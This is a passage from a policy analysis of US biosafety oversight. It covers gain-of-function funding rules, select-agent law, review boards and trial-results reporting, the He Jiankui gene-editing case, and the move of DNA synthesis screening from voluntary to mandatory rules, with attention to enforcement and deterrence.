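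One disputed case concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the project did not need the department's review, but required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH also said that the viruses involved were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it.

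In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, partly because of its reporting failures. This was a severe penalty for a group that depended on federal grants. But it came more than five years after the experiment, and after years of pressure from Congress over the origins of the pandemic. Other grant holders have little reason to expect punishment from a funder that checks this slowly.

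In December 2022, Congress passed a law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §6627*, that gave the White House science office one year to establish or update a policy on enhanced pathogens. The new policy came out in May 2024, about four months late, and was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in October 2024 at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. Participants supported its aims but found its key terms undefined and its wording confusing. One said that the people in charge of the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". The workshop recorded the opinions of invited participants, so it cannot show how laboratories would have behaved, but it suggests that even willing institutions would have applied the policy in different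 ways.

They never had to try, because President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. Wolinetz (2024) had argued in Senate testimony that oversight needs flexible instruments because policy seldom keeps up with science. Funding conditions are flexible in this way, but that also lets a new administration scrap a rule that institutions have spent a year preparing for.

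### The law on select agents

Some microbes fall under a licensing law. The Federal Select Agent Program, which took its present form under a 2002 statute passed after the 2001 anthrax letters, covers several dozen agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. A laboratory must register before it can hold one, whoever pays for the work. The FBI screens everyone with access, inspectors visit the laboratory, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Possession without registration can bring up to five years in prison.

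Laboratories have broken this law too. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium. The university reported the infection only the following year, after a watchdog group had requested its records. Federal officials then suspended all of the university's work on listed agents, and it paid $1 million in 2008. The program also failed to prevent an Army laboratory in Utah from shipping live anthrax to other institutions for about a decade. Its staff thought they had killed the bacteria.

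Another gap in the law is that it depends on a list, so a scientist who makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous may not need to register. Federal officials have since tried to fill that gap with funding conditions.

### Executive Order 14292 and its deadlines

Executive Order 14292, issued in May 2025, directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to write a new policy within 120 days. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. In June, NIH told grant holders to search their projects for this research. The June notice, which the University of Maine quotes, ended support for such projects in "countries of concern" or places without adequate oversight, and suspended the others. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were paused,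 about half of them on tuberculosis.

The policy was due by 2 September 2025. Later that month, the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed with nothing published. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on 28 July. An executive order binds the agencies under the president, but nobody outside the government can sue over a missed deadline. NIH could stop payments within weeks because it controlled the money and didn't need a new definition to act cautiously.

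### What the July 2026 policy requires

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Research that merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency may fund it after a review.

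The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work within permitted limits. A single government-wide review body then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days.

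The funding agencies set up this body, its members include officials, and it only makes recommendations, although the policy describes it as an independent third party. The agency that wants the research can still approve it. The main improvement on P3CO is that agencies must also forward statements from scientists who said their work was not dangerous. The body may audit up to a quarter of these each year, so it can find projects that nobody referred. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a bill that would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its sponsor, Senator Rand Paul, wants the board's decisions to bind the agencies, which would make it a formal decision structure in the full sense.

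Once work is under way, a scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected result can lead to both the scientist and the institution losing their current funding and being barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

| | Select Agent Program | July 2026 policy |
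|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Statute | Executive order and award terms |
| Who must comply | Anyone holding a listed agent | Recipients of federal life sciences money |
| What it covers | Listed microbes and toxins | Any biological agent, judged by the likely result |
| Decision in advance | Federal registration | Funding agency, after a recommendation |
| Checks | Inspections and FBI screening | Written statements and audits |
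| Heaviest penalty | Prison | Five years without funding, and damages |

### How a false statement becomes expensive

The policy also requires agencies to include False Claims Act terms in every life sciences award. This statute lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but excludes honest mistakes. The false statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. Under the new terms, recipients must confirm in advance that compliance with the policy is material. The law firm Butler Snow warns in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research* that institutions' certifications therefore carry significant risk.

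Suppose a university obtains a $2 million grant by falsely certifying that a project is harmless. If a court counted the whole grant as the government's loss, the university would owe three times that amount, or $6 million, before penalties. A private person who brings the case usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the recovery, here $900,000 to $1.8 million. The law therefore raises the chance of detection as well as the fine, because it rewards technicians and students for reporting misconduct that a federal auditor cannot see. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a case that a former employee had brought over fabricated data in federal grants.

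The threat has limits. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a requirement material just by calling it material. The government also weakens its case if it keeps paying after learning of a breach. A vague definition helps the defence too, because it is hard to prove that a scientist knowingly misapplied a term that experts disagree about.

### Guidance that had not arrived

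One passage of the policy gives the agencies 120 days to issue detailed instructions, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, included no such guidance and still advised institutions to watch for it. By then, NIH had issued instructions for a separate policy on screening DNA orders.

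The delay keeps the projects stopped in 2025 on hold until NIH sets its requirements. Some have waited well over a year for a review procedure that could clear them. Universities also have to set up their committees by 16 January, possibly before they know what the committees should look for.

### Vague terms and lost research

ASPR, the preparedness office of the health department, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it could prove anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how it is applied. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

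Lipsitch's complaint is fair. The seven outcomes cover some ordinary work, such as adapting a virus to infect laboratory animals, so whether the ban applies depends almost entirely on whether the consequences could be serious enough. The policy gives examples of such consequences, including a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but sets no threshold for how likely they must be. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the possible benefit to new medicines. The ban therefore still requires the case-by-case judgement it was supposed to replace.

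Heavy penalties make vague wording more harmful. A scientist gains little from one borderline experiment, while the university could lose all its federal life sciences funding, so both have good reason to avoid work that the policy allows. The tuberculosis projects are the clearest example. Tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, but NIH paused those projects under the broader instructions of 2025. NIH may release many of them after the new reviews, as it did with 10 of the 21 projects paused in 2014.

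The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down whole categories of research would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch and others have argued that safer methods could provide many of the same benefits. Virologists reply that weakened or substitute viruses often behave differently from the real ones, according to Gillum and colleagues' review of the debate. Nobody has measured how much the risky experiments have improved preparedness, and the probability that one of them will start a pandemic is just as uncertain.

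### Research without federal money

In 2022 Boston University researchers made a hybrid Covid-19 virus, and NIH officials complained that nobody had told them beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. NIH later concluded that the work did not fall under P3CO. Under the July 2026 policy, a university with federal life sciences funding would have to assess such work and, once a year, report any that met the policy's definitions. It could still carry out a banned experiment with private money, because the policy "strongly" encourages but does not require it to have plans for stopping one.

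A funding ban is even less of a threat to an organization that takes no federal money. Five years without grants could ruin a university department but would not affect a company that never wanted them. The policy calls for such organizations to adopt similar oversight and suggests that refusing may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute, and leaves the options for a working group to explore.

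In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The laboratory had no federal grant that could be withdrawn, and no federal agency had been inspecting it.

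## Research on people: ethical codes, review boards and reporting laws

American oversight of experiments on people also began as professional advice and later became a condition of public funding. Unlike oversight of pathogen research, it has left a large public record. Since 2007, federal law has required researchers to post the results of many clinical trials in an online registry, where anyone can check whether they did.

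### Codes without enforcement

In August 1947 American judges in Nuremberg convicted 16 German doctors and officials, most of them over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The judges could punish the defendants for war crimes, but their list created no duty for doctors elsewhere. Germany had issued similar guidelines in 1931, when its interior ministry told doctors to obtain consent and not to exploit patients' poverty, but these did not prevent the camp experiments.

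The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. A 1975 revision added that an independent committee should review each study and that journals should reject research that violated the declaration. Many countries later wrote parts of the declaration into law, but the association cannot punish a doctor who ignores it.

In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 studies he considered unethical. In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some developed rheumatic fever. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. Beecher chose these examples, so they don't show how common such research was. But he also reviewed 100 consecutive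 human studies in one leading journal and judged 12 unethical. He did not ask for new rules, because he trusted a conscientious researcher more than a signed consent form.

The US Public Health Service was meanwhile running a worse study. Since 1932 it had followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the untreated disease did to them. It told them they had "bad blood" and let them think they were receiving treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers kept it from them. The researchers published their findings for decades, so none of this was secret within the profession. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, complained in 1966, but in 1969 an expert panel decided to continue the study. It ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported it. By then syphilis had killed at least 28 of the men.

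In 1966 the US Public Health Service began requiring the institutions it funded to review research on people before the research started. The requirement did not cover the Tuskegee study, because the Service ran that study itself and needed no grant.

### What a review board can stop

The National Research Act of July 1974 required each institution seeking federal grants for research on people to set up an institutional review board to review the research before it began. In 1981 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, extended similar rules to the drug and device trials it regulates, whoever pays for them.

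A review board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Researchers send it their study plan and consent form. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and it can suspend a study already under way. The head of the university cannot overrule a refusal. Review boards therefore have a formal structure for making decisions, unlike the new federal body for pathogen research. Their independence is limited, however, because most members of a university board work for the university, and companies pay commercial boards to review their trials.

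The government has sometimes enforced these rules severely. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal officials halted nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The university's review board had approved the study, but the researchers had missed old reports that the chemical could damage the lungs. The officials also found that the board did not discuss most proposals individually at its meetings.

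Researchers complain that boards are slow, inconsistent and preoccupied with paperwork. The physician Lee Green and his colleagues documented all three problems in 2006, after seeking approval for one low-risk observational study at 43 American veterans' clinics. One clinic exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. Most revisions concerned the wording of the consent form, and 12 sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Since 2020, most federally funded studies run at more than one American site have had to use a single board, which should reduce duplication.

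Boards can also be too lenient. In 2009 congressional investigators made up a company and a surgical gel and asked three commercial boards to approve a trial. Two refused and the third approved it.

Nobody has measured how much harm the review boards prevent. In 2023, almost half a century after Congress required the boards, the Government Accountability Office recommended that federal officials work out how to judge whether they are effective. No American study comparable to Tuskegee is known to have started since 1974, but the boards may not be the only reason, because public attitudes to race and consent have also changed, as has the risk of a lawsuit.

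Private research that the FDA does not regulate can still avoid review. In 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in order to study their emotions. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its review board did not need to assess the experiment because Facebook had carried it out.

### Who posts trial results

Researchers who hide failed trials can make a useless drug look effective. If they test such a drug in 40 trials, chance alone will produce an apparent benefit in about one of them at the usual statistical threshold. Doctors who see only that trial will think the drug works.

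The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Registrations grew quickly when leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would not publish unregistered trials. Between May and October that year, the number of registered trials rose by 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. The journals' rule had no legal force, but editors could enforce it by rejecting papers. The 2007 FDA Amendments Act then required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to post results for many trials within a year of completion.

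Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012), in *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared trials under this duty with trials outside it. Their sample was 1,465 trials that had finished in 2009, had at least one American site and were not in the earliest phase of testing. They classified 738 of the trials as subject to the deadline because those trials tested drugs the FDA had already approved. Of these, 22 percent had posted results, compared with 10 percent of the other 727.

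Researchers had not volunteered for either group, so the usual selection effect does not explain the gap. But the groups differed in other ways, so the law may account for only part of the 12 points. A company with an unapproved drug, for instance, has commercial reasons to keep its results from competitors. Prayle and colleagues also had to infer each trial's legal status from public records and could not see which sponsors had obtained extensions. Among trials that gave the drug's brand name, which made its status clearer, 28 percent had reported. *FDA disagrees with BMJ study* (Hawkes, 2012) reports that the FDA denied sponsors were flouting the law. A larger study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015), found that 13.4 percent of 13,327 trials probably covered by the law had reported within a year.

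Both studies included some trials that the law did not cover, because its scope was unclear until the government issued a detailed rule in 2016. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured compliance under that rule. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 percent of these trials, including 40.9 percent that met the deadline. The on-time share had not risen since July 2018.

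The two studies counted different sets of trials, so the increase in compliance from 22 to 41 percent shouldn't be credited to the new rule. DeVito and colleagues also had no comparison group outside the law. The timing of the submissions is better evidence that the law had an effect. Both companies and other sponsors posted many more results as the one-year deadline approached, and they would have had little reason to care about that date without the law.

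Companies report trial results more often than universities and public bodies, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from hiding bad ones. In Prayle and colleagues' sample, 40 percent of trials funded only by industry met the requirement, against 9 percent of the rest. DeVito and colleagues found the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent, among trials sponsored by the US government. In France, registries had results within three years for 69 percent of private trials completed in 2021 but only 21 percent of public ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Large companies employ people to handle such filings, while a hospital researcher may have no help and may not know about the deadline. This pattern fits Chayes and Chayes's view that most breaches come from a lack of capacity. However, companies are less likely than other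 sponsors to report a trial once it is overdue, so some may still be withholding results deliberately.

Compliance is much higher for the trials that companies use to win FDA approval. The table shows how many of these trials had results in the registry. The drug figures come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou and colleagues, 2018) and the device figures from *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

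| Trials behind FDA approvals | Before the 2007 law applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric drugs | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| High-risk heart devices | 7 of 48 (15%) | 98 of 117 (84%) |

A company applying for approval must certify that it has met the registry's requirements, and it badly wants a favourable decision. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other pressures towards openness may have contributed. But sponsors posted 32 of the 41 later drug results within 30 days of approval, the legal deadline for newly approved drugs, and general goodwill is unlikely to explain that timing.

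Reporting rates can be very low when there is no legal duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6 percent of the universities' trials met the World Health Organization's voluntary standards. The American law covered almost none of the overdue trials. Some results may have appeared elsewhere, but 1.6 percent is still far below the 31.4 percent for the US government's trials.

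### A fine that nobody has paid

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. In practice the agency was treating a binding rule much like a voluntary one. An FDA official told them in 2018 that the agency's goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law".

The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. That comes to about $5.5 million a year. But before a sponsor risks a fine, the FDA sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to correct the problem. A sponsor can therefore ignore the deadline and post the results only once a letter arrives. In the inequality set out earlier, F is large but p has so far been zero.

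Letters are also rare. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no penalty for any of the eight as of July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

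The FDA (2026) says that 29.6 percent of the trials most likely to fall under the law have no results in the registry. DeVito and colleagues had put the share at 36.2 percent, so reporting may have improved somewhat, although the methods differ. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, again seeking "voluntary compliance".

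Publicity is the main alternative to fines. After a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to start imposing penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The group also contacted 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. The gain is small, and there was no comparison group to show whether it would have happened anyway.

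### Declaring the outcome in advance

Registration can also change what researchers report, because they have to name the main outcome they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8 percent) showed a benefit.

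One explanation is that earlier researchers measured many outcomes and presented whichever had worked as the main result. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half could have claimed success if their researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards. The later trials did not face noticeably tougher comparisons, since 64 percent used a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the earlier ones.

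Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the drop. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry opened, so most of the researchers probably planned their studies before they had to register them. Registration could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes before publication. But the drop may also reflect the institute's growing involvement in designing trials and improvements in ordinary heart treatment, which left less benefit for another drug to add.

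A change in what the trials measured seems to explain little of the drop. Earlier trials may have more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which drugs can change more easily than the risk of death. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards, by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables.

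Registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes. In 2015 and 2016, Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the researchers' stated plans. Only 9 had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The team sent 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. The registry made the discrepancies easy to find, but the editors often did not act on them.

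### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, because people without a working copy are resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children.

Scientists had warned against this. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the summit, but the statement was not binding.

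Chinese health ministry guidelines from 2003 also prohibited altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes. These guidelines had some force because Chinese fertility clinics need official certification. But *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national rules, notes that ministry guidelines are less directly enforceable than legislation.

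According to the official investigation quoted in *Making sense of it all*, He Jiankui secretly assembled a team in 2016 and evaded supervision. He recruited eight couples using forged ethics review papers. People with HIV could not legally use assisted reproduction in China, so the team had other people take the blood tests in their place. The ethics approval requirement failed because nobody checked in time that the approval was genuine.

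On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and gave lighter sentences to two embryologists who had helped him, according to *Human genome editing*. His crime was practising medicine without a licence, a charge that would have been much harder to bring against a qualified doctor who had edited the embryos. Britain and France, by contrast, had maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years for similar conduct.

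China then changed its law. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a new article of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, which requires research on human genes and embryos to follow national rules and not endanger health or offend ethics. A criminal law amendment in force since March 2021 makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes a draft regulation on the clinical use of new biomedical technologies that health officials had circulated in 2019. The final version took effect in May 2026.

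It is unclear whether a stronger law would have stopped He Jiankui. When biologists paused their experiments in 1974, anyone who broke the pause could get credit for the work only by admitting the breach. He Jiankui expected fame from his announcement, but he kept the work secret until the twins had been born and nobody could undo it. The new criminal penalty may better deter the embryologists and clinic staff whose help such a project needs, since they would risk prison for little of the fame.

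## DNA synthesis screening: a voluntary norm becomes a condition of funding

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a supplier a sequence, the string of letters that describes a gene, and the supplier mails them the molecule. Screening means that the supplier checks the order and the customer before shipping. It compares the sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins, verifies the customer's identity, and confirms that they have a legitimate use for the DNA. A match does not automatically block the sale, because vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses. The supplier reviews the order and can ask for more information, refuse the sale, or report the order to the FBI.

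For most of the industry's history, screening was voluntary for suppliers. In November 2026 the United States made it a condition of federal research funding that scientists buy from suppliers that screen.

### The industry consortium

In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA to show how little suppliers checked. The 2004 law arguably also covered the harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies began to organise partly to prevent misuse and partly to get better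 rules than the 2004 law.

In 2009 the companies disagreed over how strict their voluntary standard should be. An association founded by German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper but less thorough method, a fully automated check against a preselected, continually updated list. They withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review.

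So competition did not push this voluntary standard down to the cheapest version available. The government was drafting its own guidance at the time, and that probably gave the companies a reason to look responsible. Consortium members agreed to screen every order and keep records for eight years. Since 2017 they have also promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories.

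### Federal guidance in 2010 and 2023

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. It asked suppliers to check orders for sequences from microbes and toxins already under legal control, and to watch for warning signs about customers. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had recommended compulsory standards and wanted federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and would not need to set up a regulator.

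A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that compliance with the guidance was widespread. This is weak evidence that the guidance changed much, since the guidance largely followed what the consortium was already doing. Some people in the industry considered it a lower standard than their own.

The department's 2023 revision extended the guidance to RNA and shorter sequences, and advised customers and resellers as well as suppliers. It also recommended that manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, check sequences before the machine makes them, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. But it recommended keeping records for only three years, or eight if possible, while consortium members had promised eight from the start.

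### The cost of being careful

Making DNA has become much cheaper, but paying experts to review suspicious orders has not. Suppliers told the government in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose an expert who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on one order in 50, adding an average of $1 to the cost of each order. That adds 2 percent if the DNA costs $50 to make, but 10 percent if it costs $10. A firm that skips the checks can charge less and ship sooner.

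Suppliers have selfish reasons to screen. Some sequences are legally controlled, so a company that sends them to an unauthorised customer can be liable even though no law requires it to screen. An attack with synthetic DNA would also damage the whole industry's reputation. However, a careful supplier pays the full cost of its checks, while its rivals share the benefit of avoiding an attack.

### What happened when someone tested the suppliers

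Epstein and colleagues report in their policy history that 36 of 38 suppliers in a 2023 FBI-approved test shipped material that screening was meant to stop. Twelve of the 36 were consortium members. Only two suppliers did not ship, so membership cannot have made much difference.

The consortium called the test misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is reasonable, because screening is supposed to let real scientists buy what they need, and the test does not show that the same companies would have supplied a stranger. But if the members did follow their protocol, the protocol needed improvement, and the suppliers outside the consortium had not promised to follow it.

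Interviews with 18 companies, published in 2024, found that suppliers generally treated each purchase as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. Their screening methods and the sensitivity of their tools varied, which the interviewers blamed on the lack of standardised oversight. Suppliers have not had to publish how many orders they refuse, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the voluntary system has prevented.

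### The framework that relied on suppliers' word

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made the voluntary practice a condition of funding. Scientists with federal life sciences grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier qualified by stating that it complied, as Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* page does. The government had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests. Neither agency had delivered by January 2025, when President Trump cancelled the executive order that assigned the work.

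*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the funding condition. Nine days later, the executive order that scrapped the new pathogen research policy also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, but they took 18 months. Meanwhile, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who were unsure which rules applied and whether the 2023 guidance was still in effect.

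### What the November 2026 policy changes

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. The main change is that the government will check what suppliers tell it. The table draws on Epstein and colleagues for the framework and on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* for the policy.

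| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Recipients of federal life sciences money |
| How a supplier qualifies | Its own statement | Use of a NIST-verified screener, plus customer checks, reports and records |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners |
| Minimum time for keeping records | 3 years | 8 years |
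| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks on buyers | Checks on buyers and on each job |

A federally funded university laboratory that needs a gene will have to choose a supplier from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The health department will maintain the list with the Department of Agriculture. The supplier must verify the laboratory's identity and send any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the sequence, through a screener that NIST has tested. The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier must also report any concern it cannot resolve.

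NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and run its own tests on screeners and suppliers. Testing is useful because it can reveal failures that a company's statement that it screens would not. In the 2023 test, 36 suppliers shipped the material. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of a story in Science, reports that Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress.

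The policy treats benchtop machines more strictly than the framework did. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also uses the False Claims Act, as the July policy on pathogen research does. A supplier that fails to qualify loses customers with federal grants but can keep selling to everyone else.

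The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told Science that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST falls behind, the new policy could end up without standards and tests, as the 2024 framework did.

### Buyers without federal grants

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding.

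The policy may still affect private buyers indirectly. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems. Federal grant holders are also a large part of the American market, so few big suppliers will want to lose them. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and under the policy agencies should merely implement it in a way that "encourages" wider use. The May 2025 executive order also called for a strategy by that November to cover research without federal money, but the strategy had not appeared by June 2026.

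Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including foreign companies. Suppliers would face audits and surprise tests. A court could order a violator to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

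Those damages may be too low to deter a large supplier. If screening costs $1 an order and a company fills 500,000 orders a year, skipping it saves $500,000. With a 30 percent chance of paying the $750,000 maximum once, the expected cost is $225,000. The damages alone would make skipping unprofitable only if that chance exceeded two-thirds. But a court might count several violations, and the bill would also bar federally funded buyers from using a supplier that broke the rules. The surprise tests could do more than a larger fine, because they could catch weak screening that an audit of paperwork might miss.

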